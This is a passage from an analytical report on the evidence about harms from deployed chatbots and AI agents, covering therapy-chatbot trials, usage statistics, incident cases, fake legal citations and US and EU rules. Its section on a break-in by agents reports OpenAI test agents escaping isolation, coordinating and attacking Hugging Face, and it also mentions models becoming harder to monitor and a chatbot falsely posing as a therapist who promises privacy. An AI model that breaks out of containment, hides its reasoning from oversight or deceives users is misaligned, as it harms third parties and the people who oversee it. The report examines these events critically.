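| Contractor and Reyes | Undergraduates at one college | School pupils; adults outside university |

The eligibility criteria for the Therabot trial come from its entry in a trial directory, Veeva's *Chatbot for depression anxiety and eating disorders*. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, which pools trials on depression and anxiety, does not fill the gaps in who has been studied, because it left out children under 14, people at risk of suicide and people with psychotic disorders. In a survey of 1,060 teenagers cited by *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, 12% had used AI companions for emotional or mental health support.

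Researchers usually have a decent reason for excluding people from studies. Kuta and colleagues excluded psychiatric patients to minimise the risk of distress or adverse reactions. But that risk is also the main reason to want evidence about these patients, and anyone can use ChatGPT without being screened.

Even if a trial includes vulnerable people, harm to them can be hidden if researchers report only an average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of users improve by 3.5 points on the depression scale and the most vulnerable 5% get worse by 10. The average user still improves by 2.8 points, and the trial looks like a success. Researchers would need enough vulnerable participants to report their results separately.

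Researchers can recruit people at higher risk if someone is ready to respond. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* describes a study of Sona, a mental health chatbot that alerts clinicians to signs of suicide risk. Few people in a general sample mention suicidal thoughts, so the second phase included only people with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety. The study examined risk detection, not whether Sona made anyone better. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* mentions a supervised trial with hospital inpatients that still excluded people with active psychosis.

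### When the alternative is no help

Supporters of therapy chatbots argue that most people who need help get none. Even in rich countries, fewer than half of adults with a mental illness receive any treatment, according to figures that Kuta and colleagues cite. Only 23% of people with depression in those countries get treatment that meets a minimum standard, and in poorer countries only 8% do. The Therabot team told Theravive that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every mental health provider. On this view, a chatbot should be compared with the user's real alternative, which is to wait, often for months, rather than with a good therapist.

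The Therabot trial supports this argument better than it supports any claim that chatbots match therapists, because it compared the chatbot with a waiting list. That is a weak comparison for judging a new treatment, but it is the right one for somebody who is waiting for care. For adults with depression or anxiety who resemble the participants, the expected benefit is substantial.

The usual reply is that the benefit came with screening and supervision, and a public chatbot may have neither. Therabot's own researchers caution that such tools are far from ready for unsupervised use, DHInsights reports. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* reports no adverse events among Therabot's 106 users. The true rate could be far lower, but that result can't rule out a rate of nearly 3%, or up to 30,000 people harmed per million users, even with staff monitoring and the highest-risk patients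 excluded.

People without treatment are also a mixed group. Some have mild symptoms and prefer to deal with them alone, so a chatbot doesn't replace care they would otherwise get. Others are severely ill and have never seen anyone who could tell them so. The argument that chatbots improve access to care is strong for people with mild or moderate symptoms. The trials haven't measured the benefit or the harm for people who are suicidal or psychotic, and a shortage of therapists is not evidence that chatbots are safe or effective for them.

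Offering a supervised chatbot to people on waiting lists would meet much of the objection, but supervision takes scarce staff time. If each of a provider's 1,600 patients received 260 replies, as in the Therabot trial, staff would have to read 416,000 replies. At ten seconds each, that would take about 1,150 hours, well over half of one person's working year. Software that passes only the worrying conversations to staff would need far less of their time, but patients would then depend on it to recognise a crisis they may only hint at.

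## Usage records and incident reports from deployed systems

Most trials of therapy chatbots exclude the people at highest risk, so some evidence about safety appears only after release. Companies' usage records cover huge numbers of people but rarely show what happened to them after a conversation. Doctors, courts and journalists report individual cases of harm, but these reports don't show how many other people used the same product safely.

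### What people ask about their health

In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) analysed over 500,000 health conversations that people around the world had with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot in January 2026. Software removed names and other identifying details, and a language model summarised each conversation. A model also sorted the conversations by what the user wanted.

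General questions, such as how a medicine works, made up 40.7% of conversations. Another 18.9% were about a particular person's symptoms or conditions, and 3.9% were about emotional wellbeing. The true share of personal questions may be higher, because the software counted unclear cases as general. For example, someone who asks about the side effects of a diabetes drug may be taking it.

Personal questions were more common in the evening and at night, when most clinics are closed. About one in seven questions about symptoms or conditions were about someone other than the user, such as a child or an elderly parent. A user may not know how much pain a baby is in, for example, so the chatbot may get even less of the information it needs than it did in Bean's trial, where adults described symptoms from a script.

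Costa-Gomes and colleagues saw what people asked but not what happened next. If a parent asks about a feverish baby and then closes the chat, the record looks the same whether or not the family went to hospital. The half a million conversations are a sample, and the paper doesn't say how many health conversations Copilot had in total.

Surveys provide some usage figures from outside the companies. In a 2026 poll cited by Hua and colleagues, 32% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider. They make up about 13% of all US adults, and a wrong answer could affect whether they get any care.

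Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports that nearly a third of adults in a study who used generative AI had turned to it for help with their mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, the share was almost half. Emotional wellbeing makes up a much smaller share of Copilot's health conversations, but this is compatible with the study's findings because it is a share of conversations rather than people.

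### How much freedom users give agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on its models. Claude Code's default setting is to ask for approval before every action. New users turned this off in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

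Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. It argues that requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. This is consistent with the argument for keeping an off-switch even where step-by-step approval fails.

However, the records can't show how many mistakes users missed, because a user who misses a mistake doesn't interrupt. Users gave missing technical context or a correction in only 32% of interruptions, and in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more help. People who return 750 times may have trusted the tool more from the start.

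A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of actions by the customers' agents, and 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. These figures are reassuring about typical use, but 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 actions, and human involvement was less common in harder work. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on the most complex.

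Anthropic's model, Claude, made these classifications and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether some actions were real or part of a test, or whether a person later reviewed the result in a customer's software.

Nearly half the agent actions in Anthropic's data were in software engineering, where users can often run the code to see whether it works. A lawyer or doctor may need to redo much of the work to check an agent's output, so the findings may not apply to law or medicine. The data are also from late 2025 and early 2026, and agents have become much more capable since.

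### Estimates of users in crisis

A chatbot company can also search its records for signs that users are in danger. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show possible signs of a crisis or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI published only percentages, but Gizmodo used the company's user count to convert the first two percentages into numbers of people. The third number follows from the same count.

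| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The same person can appear in more than one row. The first two rows also don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, because any service with 800 million users will have many who are suicidal or psychotic.

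OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially, partly because software that looks for rare events raises many false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 users in every million are in crisis, and that the software detects 90% of them but also flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would miss 100 people in crisis, flag 900 correctly and flag 999 others wrongly, so the company's estimate would be nearly twice the true number. In a later update, OpenAI acknowledges that signs of risk can be subtle or spread across several messages.

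OpenAI estimates that an update to its model cut the share of inadequate replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it doesn't say what the share was in ordinary use. By Gizmodo's count, about nine million messages a week contain signs of suicidal thinking. A 65% cut would leave 31,500 inadequate replies a week if 1% were inadequate before the update, but only 315 if 0.01% were.

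OpenAI reports that the new model gave acceptable replies in 91% of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. But OpenAI chose those conversations because they were difficult, so the percentages don't show how often the model replies acceptably in ordinary use. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI also agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

### What outsiders cannot check

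Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI each hold the conversations behind their figures. They also defined the categories, ran the software that sorted the conversations, and chose what to publish. Outside researchers can't recount the conversations, check the sorting for mistakes, or find out whether a user later went to hospital.

Access to people's medical questions is restricted for good reasons, but the restrictions also prevent other researchers from checking the findings. Costa-Gomes and colleagues report that human labels agreed with their software's, but give no figure. Microsoft keeps the data only as long as it needs to analyse them and validate the findings, so the data might already be deleted when someone else wants to re-examine them.

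The companies also have products to sell. Microsoft published the Copilot study the same week it released Copilot Health (Fortune, 2026). This doesn't make the results wrong, and OpenAI had little commercial reason to reveal that over a million users a week may be considering suicide.

Outsiders can check a deployed system by setting up test accounts. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* describes a dispute about ChatGPT for Teens, a version that can alert parents. OpenAI reported that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day and that under 2% chat for more than three hours without stopping. The non-profit Common Sense Media created more than a dozen accounts and found that alerts about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders often arrived late or not at all.

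OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account, and that much of the testing may have finished too early. Common Sense Media said some accounts had been linked long enough. Even if that is true, a dozen accounts can show only that alerts sometimes fail. OpenAI's records could help show how often they fail for real families.

### A poisoning after advice about salt

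Outsiders can examine a published case more closely than a company's totals. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no history of mental illness. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and doctors held him involuntarily. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, over 200 times the top of the normal range.

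A man who had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

The laboratory result leaves little doubt that bromide poisoned the man, but ChatGPT's role is less certain because the doctors never saw his conversation with it. He had read that bromide could replace chloride, though the doctors think this probably referred to other purposes, such as cleaning. When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide. It also included a statement that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

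The case is good evidence that a plausible answer can contribute to serious harm when nobody checks what the user does with it. It provides little evidence about current models. Illingworth (2026), in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, put the man's question to four chatbots, and none repeated the mistake. But developers are especially likely to have fixed a well-known error, so his test doesn't show that similar errors have become rare. He is now more concerned about what the chatbots leave out.

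### Lawsuits over a companion chatbot

The cause of harm is harder to establish with companion chatbots. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the companion service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had been struggling with his mental health, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Other families also sued. A year after Garcia's suit, the company barred teenagers from talking to its chatbots (Nolan, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, 2025).

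In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several of the lawsuits. Fortune (2026) reported that the terms are secret and that the court filings contain no admission of liability. The settlements therefore don't establish whether the chatbot caused any of the deaths. In *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, Calvert (2026) expects a long period of litigation over the questions the settlements leave open.

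If a chat log shows that a chatbot responded badly to a child in crisis, that may be reason enough to change the product, but we can't tell from the log what the child would have done without the chatbot. As with heavy use in Fang's trial, causation could run in either direction. Psychiatrists face the same problem with delusions. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a patient who first developed psychosis while using a chatbot, but they say it remains unclear how often such cases are new illnesses and how often existing ones that got worse.

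Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The bankruptcy doesn't prove that the product was dangerous, because a safe product can lose money too. NDTV Profit's *How A $1 Billion 'Emotional AI' Startup Collapsed in Just Three Years* also notes that the filing alone doesn't explain the company's finances.

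The bankruptcy also affects who holds the evidence. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names a buyer that bid over $32 million for the company's platform. According to Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, the offered assets included users' private conversations. Jones also cites a court filing in which a Character.ai chatbot, posing as a therapist, promised a tester that anything they shared would stay private.

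The buyer in Character.AI's bankruptcy sale will not get the accounts or data of users under 18, CNA reports. *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (Geoghegan, 2026) reports that state attorneys general oppose the sale of user data and asked to delay the hearing by a week. In early December, a judge had not yet approved the sale. Deleting the children's conversations would protect their privacy, but it would also destroy some of the best evidence about what happens when teenagers use AI companions for months.

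### False citations in court

Court filings offer much clearer evidence, because anyone can check whether a case exists. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes how a judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers in 2023 for a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about such errors. It listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026). *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 confirmed or suspected cases in the UK.

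An analysis in Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* classified 3,609 errors. Invented cases made up 53%, false descriptions of real cases 26%, and false quotations 20%. In 60% of the US cases, the person responsible had no lawyer. Many of these people can't afford one, so it is often fairer to compare their filings with what they would have written alone than with a lawyer's.

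Judges' own orders have also contained these errors. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes an order from a federal court in Mississippi that cited a nonexistent decision and statements from fictitious people. A law clerk had used a generative AI tool, and neither the clerk nor the judge stopped the draft before it became public. An appeals court cancelled the judge's later injunction and moved the case to another judge.

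The more than 2,000 cases in Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, show that false citations in court filings are widespread and that professional review doesn't reliably catch them. We can't tell from them what share of AI-assisted filings contain false citations because, as Charlotin says, the database doesn't track all fake citations or all use of AI in court. It includes a case only if someone notices the error and a court addresses it in a decision.

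Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. Legal Reader reports 574 US cases in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025. But *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Both can be true if cases peaked early in the year. The fall could mean that people check their citations more carefully or that newer models invent fewer citations, but judges may also have stopped writing about every fake citation they find.

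AI use was probably growing at the same time. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If AI-assisted filings increased while the number of cases fell, either the error rate fell or courts became less likely to report errors. Most of the cases involve people without lawyers, though, and the survey covered only summer associates.

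### A break-in by agents and a strike on a school

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other and about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026).

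The break-in happened during a test, before any customer was involved, but it still affected another company. It strengthens the case against full autonomy because it shows that a developer's attempt to isolate agents can fail. It doesn't show how often an ordinary coding agent with narrow permissions would do anything similar. Anthropic's averages from its customers' routine use of agents couldn't have ruled out such an incident, because the company studied actions one at a time and couldn't see how they combined. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that frontier models, the most capable ones, increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are becoming harder to oversee.

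The evidence is thinnest in the military case. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The US campaign used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by Palantir. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

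Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that the CEO, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. A developer that doesn't know how its model was used would also struggle to enforce any limits it sets on military use.

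The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. To judge what part AI played, investigators would need to know what information the system had about the building, whether it recommended the target, and what the officers saw before they approved it. A human analyst might have made the same mistake with the same data if the location data were years out of date. If the system produced targets faster than anyone could check them, its speed would be a cause, even if the software worked as designed.

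### The missing denominator

Researchers can't calculate a rate of harm from incident reports alone, because the reports include only a small share of the people harmed and don't show how many people used the system.

Over 200 million people a week ask ChatGPT about their health. If one in a million of them came to serious harm each week, there would be about 200 cases a week, or 10,400 a year. Only a handful of cases have become public, but nobody knows what share do, so the rate of harm could be low or much higher. The table shows three hypothetical examples.

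| Users seriously harmed each week | Cases per week | Share that become public | Public cases per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 200 | 1 in 1,000 | About 10 |
| 1 in 10 million | 20 | 1 in 100 | About 10 |
| 1 in 100 million | 2 | 1 in 10 | About 10 |

Someone who knew of ten cases couldn't tell which row was correct, although the first has 100 times as much harm as the last. Critics therefore can't conclude from a few terrible stories that a product is dangerous for most users, nor can a company conclude that it is safe because there are only a few.

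The bromide case shows how easily a harm can go unrecorded. The man first told doctors that he took no medicines or supplements, and mentioned the bromide and ChatGPT only once he was getting better. If he hadn't told them, they might have recorded a bromide poisoning of unknown origin. For the case to be published, the doctors also had to write it up and a journal had to accept it. A second, identical poisoning would be less newsworthy and might never be published.

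Harm from false reassurance is even easier to miss. If a chatbot tells someone with chest pain to rest and the person dies at home, the death looks like any other from a heart attack unless a relative reads the conversation. Gradual harm, such as a companion chatbot user losing touch with friends, may not look like an incident.

Incident databases have the same gaps. The AI Incident Database, which carries an abridged copy of the bromide report, lets people submit reports of harm. These can alert developers to failures they had not considered. But the number of entries, like the OECD's count, depends partly on publicity. For example, a famous lawsuit may lead other families to look through a child's phone and report what they find.

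The share of harms that are discovered probably varies widely between domains. In court, the opposing side has a strong reason to check every citation, so a larger share of errors should be found there than in patients' chat histories, which nobody has the same reason to check. Charlotin's 2,184 cases and a few medical reports therefore don't show that chatbots are more dangerous in law than in medicine.

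Even a complete list of harmed users would not show how much of the harm a chatbot caused. Suppose that 1.2 million users show signs of suicidal planning and that, without ChatGPT, one in 10,000 of them, or 120 people, would die by suicide in the following month. If ChatGPT reduced the risk by 10%, 108 would die, and if it increased the risk by 10%, 132 would die. In both cases, over 100 families could find distressing conversations with a chatbot, and in the first case nobody could identify the 12 people it had saved.

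Telling these possibilities apart requires a comparison group. OpenAI could release a safety change to a random half of its users first, then compare deaths and hospital admissions in the two halves over a long period. It would need medical records that it doesn't have and that many users would not want to share.

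## How laws and company policies draw the lines

Lawmakers and companies have to decide which uses of LLMs to allow before anyone has the health records and comparison groups needed to measure the harm. Their rules are based on evidence to the extent that new results would change them. If a better safety record would not change a rule, that rule is probably based on values, fear of lawsuits or politics.

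### How the EU sorts uses

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, mostly sorts systems by their intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions and advertising. (The provider is the company that puts the system on the market.)

| Category | What places a use there | Examples | Duties start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | It is on a list of banned practices | Scoring people on their social behaviour; reading employees' emotions at work, with medical and safety exceptions | February 2025 for most |
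| High-risk, listed use | It is on a list of sensitive uses | Hiring, exam marking, credit checks, policing | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk, part of a product | EU product safety law already covers the product and requires an outside check | Many medical devices, some machinery | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency duties only | It talks to people or generates content | A chatbot has to tell users that it is an AI | 2 August 2026 |
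| Everything else | None of the above | A spam filter | Almost no specific duties |

The EU AI Act allows the uses it labels high-risk, but the provider has to manage risks, keep records, test accuracy and design the system so that people can oversee it. A system for a use on the Act's high-risk list can avoid the label if it does only a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't profile people. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, including some with the highest stakes.

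The high-risk duties for listed uses were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July delayed them by 16 months, the National Law Review reports. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards for compliance, according to Data Protection Report (2026). The new dates reflect politics and administration, not a finding that hiring or exam software was safer than lawmakers had thought. The amendment also banned systems that create sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. That ban rests on a value judgment rather than on how well the systems work, since more realistic images would make the practice worse.

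Sorting by purpose can put one technology in every category. In *Atlas of AI Risks* (2024), Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia worked with three compliance experts to apply the Act's categories to 138 uses of facial recognition. They judged 7% unacceptable, 48% high-risk and 45% limited or low risk. For 14 uses, the experts thought the description gave too little information to choose a label. A language model wrote the list of uses, so the percentages don't describe the real market. The exercise also didn't cover LLM systems.

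A general chatbot is harder to classify because it has no single purpose. While lawmakers were still negotiating the Act, Helberger and Diakopoulos argued in *ChatGPT and the AI Act* (2023) that a provider can't predict such a system's risks from an intended purpose, because nobody builds it for a particular setting and its ease of use lets it spread very widely. Hacker, Engel and Mauer argued instead, in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023), that rules should mostly apply to specific high-risk applications, because a developer can't realistically assess every possible use of a model.

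The final Act gives each side part of what it wanted. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, and developers of the most capable ones must also assess large-scale risks. A company that turns a general system into a high-risk one, for instance by using it to rank job applicants, takes on the provider's duties.

Classifying systems by their provider's stated purpose works fairly well for businesses but leaves a gap for consumers. A system intended for triaging emergency patients is on the high-risk list. When someone with chest pain asks a general chatbot whether to go to hospital, the stakes are the same and there is less human oversight, but the chatbot probably isn't classified as high-risk because its provider never described it as a triage tool.

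### Therapy in Illinois

In August 2025 Illinois passed one of the first state laws on AI in therapy. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make therapeutic decisions or detect emotions. They must approve any treatment plan it drafts, and they need the client's written consent before using it on a recorded or transcribed session. Violators can be fined up to $10,000 per violation.

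According to Silverboard and Santana's *New Illinois Law Restricts Use of AI in Mental Health Therapy* (2025), legislators passed the Act almost unanimously, at least partly in response to news stories about harmful chatbot advice. In *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), the state's licensing department (IDFPR) gave patient protection as a reason for the law and also mentioned protecting therapists' jobs. The Act's main restriction applies whatever a chatbot's error rate. It has no provision for letting a chatbot treat clients if it does well in a trial or meets a safety standard, which makes it close to the view that only people should do this work.

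The Act could also block a supervised chatbot while allowing unsupervised ones. Therabot, a therapy chatbot that did well in a trial, talked directly with users, and staff read its replies afterwards. A licensed therapist in Illinois couldn't offer it to clients in that form. But the Act exempts public self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. If a court decided that the exemption covers general chatbots, people in Illinois could still discuss their depression with one that nobody supervises.

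The Act took effect immediately and has no expiry date. The main threat to it comes from the federal government. In March 2026 the White House urged Congress to broadly override state AI rules, according to National Law Review's *Today's Goldilocks Problem* (2026).

Utah instead allows this use, with restrictions. Its 2025 law on mental health chatbots limits what they can do with personal information and requires them to disclose that they are AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the law also gave companies a defined path to offer these tools.

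### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah also runs a regulatory sandbox, in which the state agrees not to enforce particular rules against a named company for a limited time. The best-known participant is Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines but can't start a new medicine or change a dose. In the first phase, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second, the AI sends renewals directly to the pharmacy and doctors check some of them afterwards.

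Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy justifies the programme mainly by comparing it with what patients would otherwise get. Critics wanted Doctronic to see each patient's full medical record, but the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that many human prescribers don't see it either. Telehealth doctors renew prescriptions for patients they have never met, and Utah pharmacists can give emergency refills using only the pharmacy's records. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so strictly requiring the full record would exclude many of the people who might benefit most. The office chose to make Doctronic recommend sharing the record, or a free video appointment, and to log why patients decline.

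The memorandum also acknowledges the strongest objection, which is that a pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face and an emergency doctor can examine them, while Doctronic's AI relies on a text conversation. A patient's history also matters most in long-term illness. The office replies that the approved list already leaves out the medicines for which records matter most. But the memorandum proposes requiring recent lab results for some blood thinners and a diuretic that were still on the list, which suggests that the list had not fully solved the problem.

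In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the immediate suspension of the state's AI prescription pilot and complained that nobody had consulted it. Its chair, Alan Smith, feared that nothing would happen "until we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). The state refused to suspend the pilot because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. The American College of Physicians objects to later phases without that review because a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

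The first five months of results look fairly good. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations and asked for more information on the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious. Out of every 100 requests, then, doctors wanted more information before about six or seven renewals and thought about nine referrals were unnecessary.

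The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has started an independent review. The figure rises to 97% if a renewal counts as appropriate when either of two doctors approved it, which is an easier test to pass. Doctors' agreement also doesn't show whether patients stayed healthy. After about three months, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

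Utah's rules are closer than Illinois' to being based on evidence, because a company must meet set targets before its AI gets more autonomy. Doctronic needs 250 filled prescriptions in each group of medicines and approval from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. For Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines, doctors must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the office. Samples of this size can reveal common mistakes but can miss rare ones. If the AI made a dangerous error once in 500 renewals, the first 250 would have a 61% chance of containing none.

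Doctronic's terms of service said the company couldn't be held liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Participants now need malpractice insurance or the means to cover claims themselves. Liability gives a company a financial reason to avoid errors that a small sample would miss, as long as injured patients can find out what caused their injuries.

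The programme has grown despite the objections. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots that the state announced in October 2026. August AI will renew prescriptions, Expect Fitness will plan pelvic floor exercises, and Nolla Health will prescribe for mild to moderate acne. Nolla's AI can start a treatment, which Doctronic's cannot, so two doctors have to approve each prescription at first. It can prescribe only creams and similar skin treatments, and only to adults. Doctronic's first term ended in October. The office could extend it up to twice, by a year each time, and still listed Doctronic among its refill pilots after August AI joined.

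TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* cites a warning from Michelle Mello of Stanford about "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received. Utah's agreements each cover one described product, which should help. But according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, the office was asking the medical board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals, and reviewing that many carefully will take experts a lot of time.

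### The FDA has not decided

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, but it has no settled policy on chatbots that give medical or mental health advice. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it says is neither guidance nor a proposed change of policy. MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way when the paper came out.

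The FDA's discussion paper would assess risk by how far the software goes beyond giving information towards directing or taking action, and by what happens if someone relies on a wrong output. These two factors are close to autonomy and stakes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper doesn't settle which chatbots count as devices or how much evidence each level of risk would require. The FDA's paper does make clear that a manufacturer has to evaluate the finished device and not only the underlying model, which fits the argument that safety depends on the whole system.

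Two of the FDA's questions matter especially for consumer chatbots. The first, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, is whether telling users to "talk to your doctor" makes advice less directive. If it doesn't, companies couldn't avoid regulation just by adding a disclaimer. Researchers could test the disclaimer's effect by showing it to randomly chosen users and comparing what they do with what other users do. The second question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a product's release in exchange for close monitoring afterwards. Data can inform that decision but can't settle it, because the dispute is about the burden of proof.

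The FDA has considered mental health separately. At a November 2025 meeting of its advisers, it warned that chatbots might miss suicidal thoughts, misidentify symptoms or encourage unhealthy attachment, but it has not turned those warnings into a rule for general chatbots. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency received hundreds of comments on the 2026 paper. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

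The FDA told Politico that Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals fell outside its remit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it won't intervene. Utah can suspend only its own rules, so the pilot depends partly on the federal government not intervening. A new administration could change that without any new evidence about safety.

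### What the companies allow

Company policies apply in many places where the law has no specific rule. The table compares OpenAI's *Usage Policies* of October 2025, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* of September 2025 and Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* of December 2024. The age limits come from the companies' rules for their own chatbots in late 2025. The companies can change any of these policies and age limits at any time.

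| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| General health or legal information | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Personal medical or legal advice | With conditions: a licensed professional has to be involved if the advice requires a licence | With conditions: in services for consumers, a qualified professional reviews the advice and the user learns that AI helped | With conditions: no deceptive claims of expertise, and no harmful automated decisions without human supervision |
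| Use by minors | With conditions: from age 13, with a parent's permission | Forbidden in its own chatbot; with conditions in other companies' products | With conditions: younger children need an account that a parent manages |
| Developing weapons | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden if illegal; no general ban |
| Surveillance | Forbidden in several forms, such as live face recognition in public for the police | Forbidden in several forms, with some police uses allowed | Forbidden if it tracks people without their consent |

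OpenAI's rules on advice follow professional licensing law more closely than error rates. A start-up that sells personal medical advice built on OpenAI's model must involve a licensed professional, but ChatGPT itself answers the public's health questions without one. This difference makes more sense as a way to limit liability than as a judgement about which answers are dangerous. Anthropic's condition is closer to a safety measure, but it works only if reviewers notice mistakes, and the doctors in Biro's simulation mostly failed to notice them.

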